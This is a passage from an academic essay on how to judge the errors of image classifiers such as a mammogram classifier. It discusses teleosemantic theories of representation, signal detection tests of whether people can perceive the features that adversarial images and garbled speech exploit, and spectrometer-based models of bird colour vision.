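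The pragmatic reason is weakest where human ancestors had no experience. Human perception did not evolve for reading X-rays, so there is no evolutionary reason to expect radiologists to notice the right features in them. Buckner makes the same point about protein folding and quantum physics. A feature that looks meaningless to people may still predict well, although it may also be an artefact of the machine's processing.

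Goodman's problem arises whenever anyone trains a classifier. Many rules fit the same training pictures, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds. One rule might rely on the shape of a growth and another on a faint texture, and both might give the right label for every training scan. They may still disagree on scans from a new hospital. An engineer who prefers the rule about shape because it makes sense to people has a reason like Quine's. The engineer has to test both rules on the new scans to find out which is better.

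### Whether evolution favours the truth

Quine's reply depends on useful perception being roughly accurate, which the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman disputes. Hoffman and colleagues simulated evolutionary games between perceivers that perceived the true state of their world and perceivers that perceived only what was good for them. The truthful perceivers routinely lost, and survived only if fitness rose or fell steadily with the quantity they perceived.

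A toy example shows how this can happen. An animal chooses between two pools, each holding from 0 to 10 units of water. The payoff is highest, at 5, when a pool holds five units, and it falls by one for every unit above or below that. The animal has only two possible perceptions. If these are "more than 5" and "less than 5", its average payoff is 2.5, the same as choosing at random. If they are "between 2.5 and 7.5" and "outside that range", its average payoff rises to about 3.1, even though it cannot tell a nearly empty pool from a dangerously full one.

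Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the computer but do not resemble its circuits. Animals sometimes rely on similar shortcuts. Male jewel beetles identify females by their glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases, and in Australia they ignored females in favour of discarded beer bottles with the same features.

The main weakness of this argument is that animals have more than one need. Suppose the animal at the pools now needs as much water as possible, so that its payoff equals the amount. It now gets an average of 6.25 if it perceives "more than 5" and "less than 5", but only 5, no better than chance, with the perceptions that worked better before. An animal could have a separate shortcut for every need, but as its needs multiply, it becomes more efficient to perceive the amount and work out what to do with it. So Hoffman's result applies best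 to simple perceivers with a few fixed tasks.

Hoffman also draws the much stronger conclusion that space, time and physical objects are only icons. That conclusion undermines its own evidence, since biologists learned about beetles and evolution by observing physical objects. The weaker conclusion, that a perception's usefulness to an animal does not guarantee its truth, does not have this problem. People know the beetles were wrong because they could examine the bottles in ways the beetles could not.

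### A perceiver with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles collided by chance and formed an exact copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would not notice the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a theory that defines function by past selection, none of his parts has a function. If he walks into a glass door, he has not mistaken it for an open doorway, because on that theory none of his brain states represents anything.

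Many people find this absurd, but defenders of function-based theories have several answers. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles, by chance, an exact copy of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so it has not failed to do anything, even if people are inclined to call it broken. Dretske thinks people should correct their intuitions about Swampman in the same way. Millikan and Neander compare the case to chemistry. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water, and Swampman's states might likewise resemble perceptions without being perceptions. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not *immediately* have states that definitely represent anything.

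These answers make the theory consistent, but Dretske's car also shows how limited its conclusion is. Suppose someone finds the car, fills the tank and relies on the gauge. If the needle still points to "full" when the tank is empty, the driver will be stranded. The gauge has no past, but its reading is wrong for the driver's purpose. Similarly, a hospital testing a classifier only needs to know whether the output is wrong as an answer to the hospital's question. That is much easier to decide than whether Swampman can make errors *of his own*, which is a difficult question about minds.

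### Training in place of evolution

A trained classifier is not quite like Swampman, because its weights have a history. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as the counterpart of natural selection for large language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text. On this account, the function of an arrangement of weights is its role in lowering the loss. The comparison is imperfect because mutations are random, while training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Training also usually changes one network instead of choosing among many descendants. It better fits the looser notion of selection that Justin Garson has argued for, which includes keeping some parts of a system and discarding others without reproduction.

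Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state *because* it carried that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions. When engineers train a chatbot further to give accurate answers, its success depends on facts about the world, so training preserves states that carry information about the world. A model that takes pictures as input may still represent only patterns of pixels if it lacks the right training.

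Suppose a classifier trained on doctors' labels has an internal state that responds to a faint texture, which appears around many cancers that doctors can see. Training preserved this state because it helped to predict the label "cancer". Doctors' labels usually match the disease, but training rewarded matching the label whether or not the patient was ill. So on Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, the state arguably represents what doctors would say. If the engineers had used biopsy results instead, it would be more plausible that the same state represents cancer. Neander's approach suggests that the state represents the texture, since this is what the classifier is sensitive to.

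In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's approach to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program uses to stand for words. Mallory argues for the similarly modest conclusion that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. A program that learned only which words go together would then represent facts about text, much as the classifier represents facts about labels.

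Others doubt that the comparison with evolution works at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolved to feed and flee, and loses that credibility when applied to systems selected to produce suitable language. This objection applies only partly to the classifier, which takes in images of real bodies but is rewarded for the words it produces. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects more generally that teleosemantics explains what a state represents once some organised system uses it, but not how anything comes to represent in the first place. A frog's body acts on its visual signal, whereas a classifier's output usually has no effect until a person reads it.

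In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak notes that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they behave successfully. Since people judge the success of both controllers and neural networks, he asks why networks should be special. They need not be special for the purpose of scoring outputs, since a thermostat can also give a wrong reading. His objection is stronger against the claim that training gives a network meanings of its own.

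Relying on history also has the awkward consequence that two identical classifiers can differ in whether they make errors. Suppose a computer picks weights at random and happens to produce an exact copy of the trained classifier. If only training can give states a function, the original makes errors and the copy makes none, even though both give the same output for every scan.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids this by basing functions on what people intend instead of on history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict the next word. The function of each part is whatever it contributes to the system's function. Hurshman objected that engineers cannot intend anything for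 parts of a neural network that they do not understand. The paper replies with an analogy to Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the plates contribute to that.

This proposal would be circular as an account of how minds arise in nature, because it explains what a state represents by appealing to people's intentions. The circularity is not a problem for scoring a machine, because the people who build and use it already have intentions. The proposal does have a problem when those people want different things.

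A network's states also may not match any human category. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that unusual training may give AI systems partly "alien" contents, and *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* considers whether such systems need a different theory of what fixes those contents. The classifier's state might respond to both early cancers and certain scars, a grouping for which doctors have no word. The classifier would still output "cancer", because engineers supplied that word, and the hospital acts on the output rather than the internal state.

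### Four standards for one classifier

Suppose a company designs a classifier to judge mammograms as experienced radiologists do, so that it can fill in for them when staff are short. The company trains it on old scans and the labels in the radiologists' records. A hospital then buys the classifier to find cancers that need treatment.

An output is right by the designer's purpose if experienced radiologists would agree with it, and right by the training objective if it matches the recorded label. The output "cancer" is right by the user's purpose only if the patient has a cancer that needs treatment. It is right by the facts about the object, here the breast, if the breast contains a cancer, whether or not that cancer needs treatment.

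These standards agree on most scans. The table shows four where they do not. The classifier outputs "cancer" each time.

| Scan | Designer's purpose | Training objective | User's purpose | Facts about the breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, dangerous cancer that radiologists cannot see; label "clear" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Harmless lump that radiologists take for cancer; label "cancer" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
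| Healthy breast that radiologists judge clear; a clerk typed "cancer" by mistake | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Visible cancer that grows too slowly to do harm; label "cancer" | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

The designer's purpose helps decide whether the company delivered what it set out to make. But as a standard for error, it depends on what the company had in mind. If the company had wanted to detect cancer and had used radiologists' labels only because it had nothing better, the output on the early cancer would be correct by this standard.

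The clerk's mistake shows why the training objective is a poor standard of correctness. It rewards the classifier for reproducing slips that the company, the radiologists and the hospital would all want it to ignore. It also can't be used to judge an output on a new scan unless someone specifies what the label would have been. The objective is more useful for explaining why errors happen. If the early cancer is among the training scans, it is labelled "clear", so the loss rises with the probability the network assigns to "cancer". Training therefore pushes the network away from detecting cancers the radiologists missed, although it may still detect some that share a feature with cancers they saw.

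The user's purpose explains why the hospital should care about an error, but it can make almost anything count as one. A buyer who used the classifier to forecast rain would find it wrong about half the time, but this would show only that the buyer had chosen the wrong tool. Buying a classifier to find disease does not make it good at finding disease either. On the definition in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the classifier has two functions, matching radiologists, which its designers built it to do, and finding dangerous cancers, which its users want it to do. On the early cancer it fulfils one function and fails at the other, so the definition does not settle whether it made an error.

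The facts about the breast do not depend on anyone's intentions, but they do not determine which question the classifier should answer. The breast also has a weight and a density, and the output "cancer" is not a mistake about either. In the case of the slow-growing cancer, the output is true, but a hospital that wants to treat only dangerous cancers could harm the patient by acting on it. Someone has to choose the question, and the person relying on the answer is usually best placed to choose it.

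Sometimes there is also no fact to check a system's answer against, as Buckner notes of adversarial examples, which are usually artificial pictures. A mammogram, by contrast, shows a particular patient, and there is a fact about her condition even if nobody can see it in the scan.

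## Testing whether people really cannot perceive the feature

People often take in more than they report. So when a classifier responds to something in a picture and people say they see nothing there, a separate test is needed to establish that they cannot perceive it.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, showed participants a cross for a fifth of a second and asked which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side with the cross. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% of participants said no. The researchers then told these people about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% answered correctly, although guessing would have given about 50%.

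### Why "do you see it?" is a poor question

Whether someone says they see a feature depends partly on what their visual system picked up and partly on how sure they want to be before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each look at a picture gives the observer some amount of evidence that the feature is present. This amount varies randomly from look to look, following a bell curve, and is higher on average when the feature is there. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion.

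A hit is a "yes" when the feature is present, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it is absent. The observer's sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *d′* is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. An observer with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. Shifting the criterion changes both rates but not *d′*.

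Suppose two radiologists look for a faint texture in scans, and both have a *d′* of 1, meaning they are equally able to detect it. One says yes to 69% of the scans that contain the texture and 31% of those that don't. The other is more cautious and says yes to 31% and 7% respectively. She therefore misses more than two thirds of the textures, and a study that only showed scans with the texture could not distinguish her caution from poor sight.

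Nartker and colleagues therefore included trials on which nothing unusual appeared. In their largest experiment, about 8,000 people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of the screen, and for most of them a coloured shape drifted past for five seconds. Of those shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, compared with about 7% of the others, which gives a *d′* of 2.0. The bias, *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)], is 0 for someone with no preference for either answer. Here it was 0.45, so people leaned towards "no". They may have doubted that they could describe the shape, or worried that saying "yes" would suggest they had neglected the counting.

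### Forced choice

An experimenter can avoid the criterion by showing two pictures, only one of which has the feature, and asking which one it is. The observer can't play safe by saying no, and has to pick whichever picture gives more evidence. The difference in evidence between the two pictures averages *d′*, and because each picture contributes its own random variation, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The observer is right whenever the difference favours the correct picture, so

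proportion correct = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Here Φ is the inverse of *z* and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A *d′* of 0 gives 50% correct and a *d′* of 1 gives 76%. The 63.6% who located the red line correspond to a *d′* of about 0.5. Some people prefer the left-hand picture whatever it shows, so the experimenter puts the feature on a random side each time.

The two pictures should differ only in the feature. To test the texture, an engineer could take a scan without it, add it to one copy, and check that the classifier's output changes. Comparing people and classifiers on the original task is not enough to show whether people can perceive the feature. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people and networks whether a figure drawn in straight lines was closed. People were right 88%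 of the time. A network that could use only small patches of the picture, never the whole figure, was right almost 90% of the time. It relied largely on short lines with a loose end, which in these pictures indicated an open figure. Someone who does well at this task by looking at the whole shape has not shown any sensitivity to the network's feature.

### How small an effect a test can rule out

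Suppose people choose correctly on 52% of trials, which corresponds to a *d′* of 0.07. Over 1,000 trials, the standard error for someone who is guessing is 1.6 percentage points, so guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% about one time in five. Over 10,000 trials, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, so the same 52% is four standard errors above chance, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% less than once in 10,000 experiments.

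A finding that people performed at chance means little without the number of trials. A score of exactly 50% over 1,000 trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 53.1%, or a sensitivity (*d′*) of 0.11. Over 10,000 trials, the upper limit on *d′* is about 0.035. Researchers who report that a feature is imperceptible should give this upper limit, and should decide before the experiment how much sensitivity would matter.

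An average can also hide a few people who can perceive the feature. If one person in 25 sees it perfectly and everyone else guesses, the group scores 52%. To find that person, the experimenter has to test individuals over many trials, but *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, tire when they repeat a task. Nartker and colleagues could not test individuals repeatedly, because a surprise works only once. They pooled single answers from thousands of people, so their results show that the group had some information but not which members had it.

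### Patterns that fool classifiers and influence people

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues used forced choice to test whether the patterns that fool classifiers also affect people. They designed each pattern to fool ten networks, and gave each network an extra layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, much as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a flickering mask, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

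People made more mistakes when the pattern pushed the networks towards the wrong button than when the picture was unaltered. To check that the pattern was not simply spoiling the picture, the researchers also added it upside down, which had almost no effect on the networks. Participants worked on up to three pairs of categories each, giving 91 sets of answers, and in 61 of these they were less accurate with the upright pattern than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the error rates differed by 4 to 9 percentage points.

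The upright pattern might still have done more harm because it covered important parts of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues tested this better by having people choose between two wrong answers. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed the networks towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Covering parts of the aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either answer, but for all three pairs of categories, people chose the one the pattern pushed the networks towards more than half the time.

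The experiment shows that patterns that look like meaningless speckle can influence what people think they saw in a glimpse. With unlimited time, people generally named the altered pictures correctly. The patterns were strong enough to notice, so the experiment does not show that people respond to something invisible.

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried much fainter patterns with no time limit. In one experiment, 389 participants compared two copies of the same photograph, of an omelette, for example. One copy had a pattern that pushed networks towards "cat", and the other had a pattern that pushed them towards "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions, so that habit could not raise agreement with the networks above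 chance.

The faintest pattern changed each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. People's choices followed it on 52% of trials, a small but statistically clear effect given the number of participants. A network that had not been used to design the patterns followed them on 85.3% of trials. These rates correspond to a *d′* of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. People are therefore slightly sensitive to such patterns, but someone who does so little better than chance would be almost no help in deciding what a particular picture contains.

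### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked instead whether people could guess what label a classifier had given a picture that fooled it. Many of their pictures were abstract patterns that AlexNet, a network from 2012, had confidently classified as things like "bagel" or "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments and mainly reported how many participants beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to calculate how often people chose the machine's answer.

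| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Machine's answer chosen | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns; machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same patterns; machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same patterns; 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same patterns; 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
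| Eight pictures like television static; match one to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits; nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch; two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface texture; two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, a participant had to match the machine on only two of the 48 pictures to count as beating chance, and half of those who matched it on one were counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 actual participants matched the machine on half the pictures or more. Still, they chose its label about five times as often as they would have by guessing, so the patterns had some meaning for them.

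Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues to rule out unsuitable labels. For example, the network had classified a pattern containing a glowing orange curve as "volcano". If the alternatives are random, "volcano" may be the only label that suits the curve, so the researchers offered alternatives that could also suit it, namely "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten pictures with similarly chosen alternatives, people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

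A forced-choice score depends heavily on the alternatives offered. People could see the orange curve in both versions of the test, but it helped them only when the other labels did not fit it. Picking the alternatives by hand can also make the score too low. In another of these experiments, people chose the machine's label significantly less often than they would have by guessing. People who could see nothing useful would score at chance, so a score below chance means that they saw something that led them to choose other labels.

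The pictures most likely to be truly uninterpretable were noise-like patterns that a network had classified as handwritten digits. The responses of 198 people to ten such pictures did not differ reliably from the 10% expected by chance. If we treat these 1,980 answers as independent, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a very slight ability to interpret them.

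The networks in these studies are now old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The results for people are still informative because human vision has not changed since 2018. The studies do not establish that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reviewed many such comparisons and judged the networks of the time promising but not yet adequate as models of human object recognition.

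### Speech that nobody could transcribe

The choice of test can make an even bigger difference with sound. Security researchers garbled spoken commands by removing everything that a speech-recognition program did not use. The program still recognised the commands, but nobody who was asked to write down what they heard could do so, and the researchers described the recordings as unintelligible to human listeners.

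In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new recordings by the same method and ran five forced-choice experiments, recruiting 100 people for each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every experiment.

- Listeners heard a recording played forwards and backwards, and 70.6% of their choices correctly identified the one that contained English.
- When they heard one recording at a time and judged whether it was speech, they were right 62.2% of the time.
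- They heard a familiar phrase with its last word missing, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and chose the right ending from two words 67.6% of the time.
- When the two words appeared only after the recording had finished, they were right 67.8% of the time.
- They solved sums such as "six minus two", choosing between two answers, with 64.6% accuracy.

Signal detection theory helps explain why people did better with two recordings than with one. In the experiment with single recordings, listeners identified 63.0% of the forward ones as speech and wrongly accepted 38.5% of the backward ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.62. The formula for forced choice predicts that the same listeners would be correct 67% of the time when comparing two recordings. Listeners who compared two recordings were correct 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% when Lepori and Firestone repeated the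 experiment.

The result for missing words somewhat overstates how well people understand the recordings, because the researchers used the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to recognise as speech. Choosing between "milk" and "medicine" is also much easier than understanding a command that comes unexpectedly from a phone. The experiments refute the claim that the recordings contain nothing people can understand, but they don't show that people would notice an attack in daily life.

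### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains such results with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a person or system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, but they know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee may fail to speak English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

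The distinction also helps make tests fair to machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental task demands can hide a model's abilities. Funke and colleagues found that a reported difference between people and networks in recognising objects disappeared when the two were tested under more similar conditions.

For pictures, a fair comparison has to match at least the viewing time, resolution, response options and instructions. Viewing time is hard to match because a typical image classifier processes a picture once and has no equivalent of a longer look. The best a researcher can do is test people with both short and unlimited exposures and report the results separately. Resolution is easier to match, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their blurring layer. Response options are difficult because AlexNet chose from 1,000 labels,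 more than any participant could reasonably consider, and the volcano experiment shows how much people's answers depend on which labels they are offered.

Instructions can matter too, but in Zhou and Firestone's experiments they made little difference. People chose the machine's label about 10% of the time whether they were trying to guess it or answering "What is this?"

How favourable the test conditions should be depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know how far to trust a radiologist's labels should test her at her own workstation and usual pace. But the claim that people *cannot* perceive a feature is about their competence, so a test of it should give them every reasonable advantage.

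### Four reasons for missing a feature

People may fail a fair test for different reasons, and the remedies differ. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) describes a driver who looks towards a motorcyclist and still pulls out. If the driver saw the motorcyclist but was too slow to trust that impression, training may help. If the driver saw only a blur, brighter clothing on the motorcyclist would help more. When someone fails a test on a classifier's feature, the main possible reasons are that the display does not show it, the eye cannot register it, the person does not attend to it, or the person sees it but cannot use it.

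The display is the easiest to check. Zhou and Firestone note that in many versions of the panda picture, the added pattern is too faint to change a single pixel on a monitor, so nobody looking at the screen could have seen it. Medical images can have a similar problem. Suppose a scan records 4,096 levels of grey and the monitor shows 256. Each group of sixteen neighbouring levels then looks identical, and a radiologist can separate them only by stretching a narrow range of greys across the monitor's full range. If she finds the texture after doing this, she missed it earlier because of the display rather than her eyesight.

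Even on a perfect screen, a detail may be too small for the eye to see, or differ too little from its surroundings. Vision scientists describe such limits with the just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that a given perceiver can reliably detect. Sharp vision also covers only about the central five degrees of the view, so a detail may be visible only to someone looking straight at it. Enlarging the picture or raising its contrast can make a feature visible. If people can see the feature in the enhanced picture, this suggests that they could produce better labels by working from enhanced pictures. It doesn't show that they could see the feature in the original, or make their labels for the original more reliable.

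People can miss a feature they are able to see because their attention is elsewhere. In one of the 2025 experiments, people counted the bounces of either black or white squares while an extra black or white shape crossed the screen. The share who failed to report the shape was 28.7% when it matched the counted squares in colour and 86.6% when it didn't. The tester can prevent such misses by telling people what to look for and where. A radiologist who finds the texture only after such a hint can perceive it, but she would probably still miss it in her ordinary work.

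Finally, people may see a feature without knowing what it indicates. Dujmović and colleagues mention classifiers that fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle. People see these changes but ignore them when they name the object. To test for this limit, a tester can show radiologists a set of scans and ask which one contains the texture and which one shows cancer. A radiologist who can answer only the question about the texture needs to learn what it means.

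Practice may be enough to teach someone to perceive the feature. Zhou and Firestone found that people got better at matching the static-like pictures to labels as the trials went on. But the same eight pictures stayed on screen throughout, so participants may have ruled out the ones they had already chosen. To test learning convincingly, researchers would need to tell people the right answer after each attempt and then test them on new pictures. For the mammograms, those answers would have to come from biopsies or later diagnoses rather than from other radiologists' labels.

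## How biologists assess animals that see what people cannot

For most of the history of ornithology, researchers judged the colours of birds by eye. Their judgements shaped theories of mate choice. When the males of a species are more colourful than the females, biologists often suggest that females prefer colourful males, so anyone who compares species needs to know in which ones the sexes differ. Researchers recorded the sexes as alike if they looked alike to people, using the human eye as the reference standard for what birds see.

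Evidence against this standard appeared in 1972, when Huth and Burkhardt showed that hummingbirds see ultraviolet light, and Wright showed the same for pigeons. Most plumage researchers did not change their methods for another twenty years. Bennett and Théry (2007) give several reasons for the delay in *Avian Color Vision and Coloration*. Many researchers thought the colours people see were an objective fact about feathers, and some had not heard of the experiments or did not want the complications. Spectrometers, which measure reflected light, were also expensive and cumbersome, and the first models to cover ultraviolet and visible light in a single scan appeared only in the late 1980s.

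In 1994 Bennett, Cuthill and Norris argued that researchers should stop relying on human colour vision and measure feathers across the whole range of light that birds see. Smaller and cheaper spectrometers made this practical, and experiments showed that birds use ultraviolet light to choose mates and find food. Within about a decade, measuring across the birds' full range had become the field's standard.

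### Four types of cone

People have three types of colour receptor, called cones, which are most sensitive to light at about 430, 530 and 560 nanometres. Most birds have four types. The extra one extends their vision down to about 300 nanometres, well into the ultraviolet, whereas people see almost nothing below 400. This cone responds best to ultraviolet light (355 to 370 nanometres) in some birds and to violet light (405 to 420) in others. Bird cones also contain coloured oil droplets, which narrow the range of wavelengths each cone responds to and should make similar colours easier to tell apart. Among the exceptions, the tawny owl lacks the ultraviolet or violet cone, and the bobolink, an American songbird, has five types of cone.

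Two feathers that reflect the same visible light but different amounts of ultraviolet look identical to people. In *Himalayan black bulbuls (Hypsipetes leucocephalus niggerimus) exhibit sexual dichromatism under ultraviolet light*, Hung, Yeung and colleagues (2017) found this kind of difference between male and female birds that people cannot tell apart by colour. Biologists call a colour difference between the sexes "sexual dichromatism".

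### Calculating what a bird can distinguish

In *Human vision fails to distinguish widespread sexual dichromatism among sexually "monochromatic" birds*, Eaton (2005) examined 139 songbird species in which the sexes look alike to people, and concluded that birds could see a difference in more than 90% of them. Eaton used a model that Vorobyev and Osorio published in 1998, rather than testing birds. The model predicts from the properties of an animal's eye whether the animal can tell two colours apart.

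The calculation starts with measurements of feathers, usually from museum specimens. Burns and Shultz (2012), in *Widespread Cryptic Dichromatism and Ultraviolet Reflectance in the Largest Radiation of Neotropical Songbirds*, applied Eaton's method to tanagers and cardinals. They held a probe against each patch of colour, using a rubber stopper to block room light. They then lit the patch with a xenon lamp and recorded how much light the feathers reflected at each wavelength from 300 to 700 nanometres. They used the newest specimens available because a specimen's colour can change with age.

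The researcher then calculates how much light each type of cone absorbs from the patch, known as its quantum catch. Clark, Santer and Brebner (2017), in *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances*, write it as

*qᵢ* = *rᵢ* ∫ *Sᵢ*(λ) *I*(λ) dλ

The formula multiplies the light entering the eye, *I*, by the cone's sensitivity, *S*, at each wavelength λ and adds up the results. The factor *r* adjusts for the background, since eyes adapt to their surroundings. The cone's signal, *f*, is usually the logarithm of its catch. A signal difference, Δ*f*, of 0.2 then means the cone catches about 22% more light from one patch than from the other.

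Cone signals fluctuate randomly even in steady light, and this noise limits how small a difference the animal can detect. For an animal with two types of cone, whose signals have noise with standard deviations *e*₁ and *e*₂, the model gives the difference between two colours as

Δ*S* = |Δ*f*₁ − Δ*f*₂| / √(*e*₁² + *e*₂²)

The formula subtracts one cone's change from the other's because colour vision compares the signals of different cone types. If two patches differ only in brightness, both signals change equally and Δ*S* is zero. Suppose instead that the male's patch raises one cone's signal by 0.2 and leaves the other unchanged, and that each cone has a noise of 0.05. Then Δ*S* is 0.2/√(0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 2.8.

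The unit of Δ*S* is the just-noticeable difference, so the model predicts that the animal can tell the patches apart, at least in ideal light, if Δ*S* is more than 1. As Clark and colleagues explain, Δ*S* is a number of standard deviations. It is therefore the same kind of quantity as *d′*, and a Δ*S* of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct in a forced choice.

Birds need a longer formula because they have more types of cone. Clark and colleagues derived one that works for any number of types by comparing every pair:

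(Δ*S*)² = [Σ (Δ*fᵢ* − Δ*fⱼ*)² / (*eᵢ*² *eⱼ*²)] / Σ (1/*eₖ*²)

The upper sum covers all pairs of cone types, and the lower sum covers all types. Suppose a bird has four cone types, each with a noise of 0.05, and the sexes differ by 0.2 in the ultraviolet cone alone. Δ*S* is then about 3.5. Without the ultraviolet cone, Δ*S* falls to 0 because the other three register no difference. This is roughly what happens when a person looks at the same two birds.

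However, the sexes rarely differed in ultraviolet alone, so ultraviolet was not the main reason for Eaton's result. On 58.7% of the patches, they differed by an amount that birds should be able to detect but people should not. A follow-up, *Avian Visual Perspective on Plumage Coloration Confirms Rarity* (Eaton, 2007), reports a similar figure for North American songbirds, 91.6% of 166 species. Burns and Shultz found a difference visible to birds in 97.3% of 376 species of tanager and cardinal, whereas people see a difference in about half of them.

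The model does not always reveal a difference that people miss. Young male saffron finches look like females to people. Using a similar model, Benítez Saldívar and Massoni (2018) concluded in *Lack of conspecific visual discrimination between second-year males and females* that other saffron finches cannot tell the two apart by colour either.

Human eyesight still played a small role in the new method. Burns and Shultz measured every patch that looked differently coloured to them. This procedure could miss an ultraviolet stripe within a patch that looks uniform to people.

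### Where to draw the line

A cut-off of 1 unit assumes ideal laboratory conditions, but birds meet each other in changing light among leaves. In *Pressure for rapid and accurate mate recognition promotes avian‐perceived plumage sexual dichromatism*, Luro and Hauber (2022) therefore tried cut-offs of 1, 2 and 3 units on 77 species of thrush, counting differences in brightness as well as colour. In *Light matters*, Hernández‐Palma (2016) doubled the cut-off for 33 Amazonian species whose sexes look alike to people, and reported the same comparison for Eaton's birds. The table gives the share of species in which birds could not see a difference between the sexes in any patch.

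| Birds | Cut-off of 1 | Cut-off of 2 | Cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaton's 139 songbirds | 7.2% | 39.6% | – |
| 376 tanagers and cardinals | 2.7% | 24% | – |
| 33 Amazonian species | 18.2% | 72.7% | – |
| 77 thrushes | 1.3% | 44% | 63% |

A researcher could use the same thrush feathers to report that nearly every species has a visible sex difference or that most have none. Hidden differences still look common in Eaton's sample at the stricter cut-off, but "over 90%" is the most generous estimate.

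Individual variation is another reason to distrust a cut-off of 1. *A Spectrophotometric Study* found that the crowns of male and female eared doves differed by 2.21 units on average, compared with 0.91 between two males and 1.30 between two females, so the crown seems to distinguish the sexes. But on the nape, two males differed by 1.23 units on average, so a difference of just over 1 between a male and a female may have nothing to do with sex.

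Burns and Shultz measured 805 birds from 401 species, or about one male and one female of each, which is too few to separate differences between the sexes from differences between individuals. They also counted a species as having a sex difference if any one of its patches passed the cut-off. Suppose two birds of the same sex differ by more than 1 unit on 30% of patches, and the patches vary independently. With eight patches per species, roughly the average in their study, 94% of species would have at least one such patch even if the sexes were identical. The true rate of individual variation in tanagers may be much lower, but unless that rate is known, the 97.3% figure is weaker evidence of sex differences than it appears.

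### Borrowed eyes

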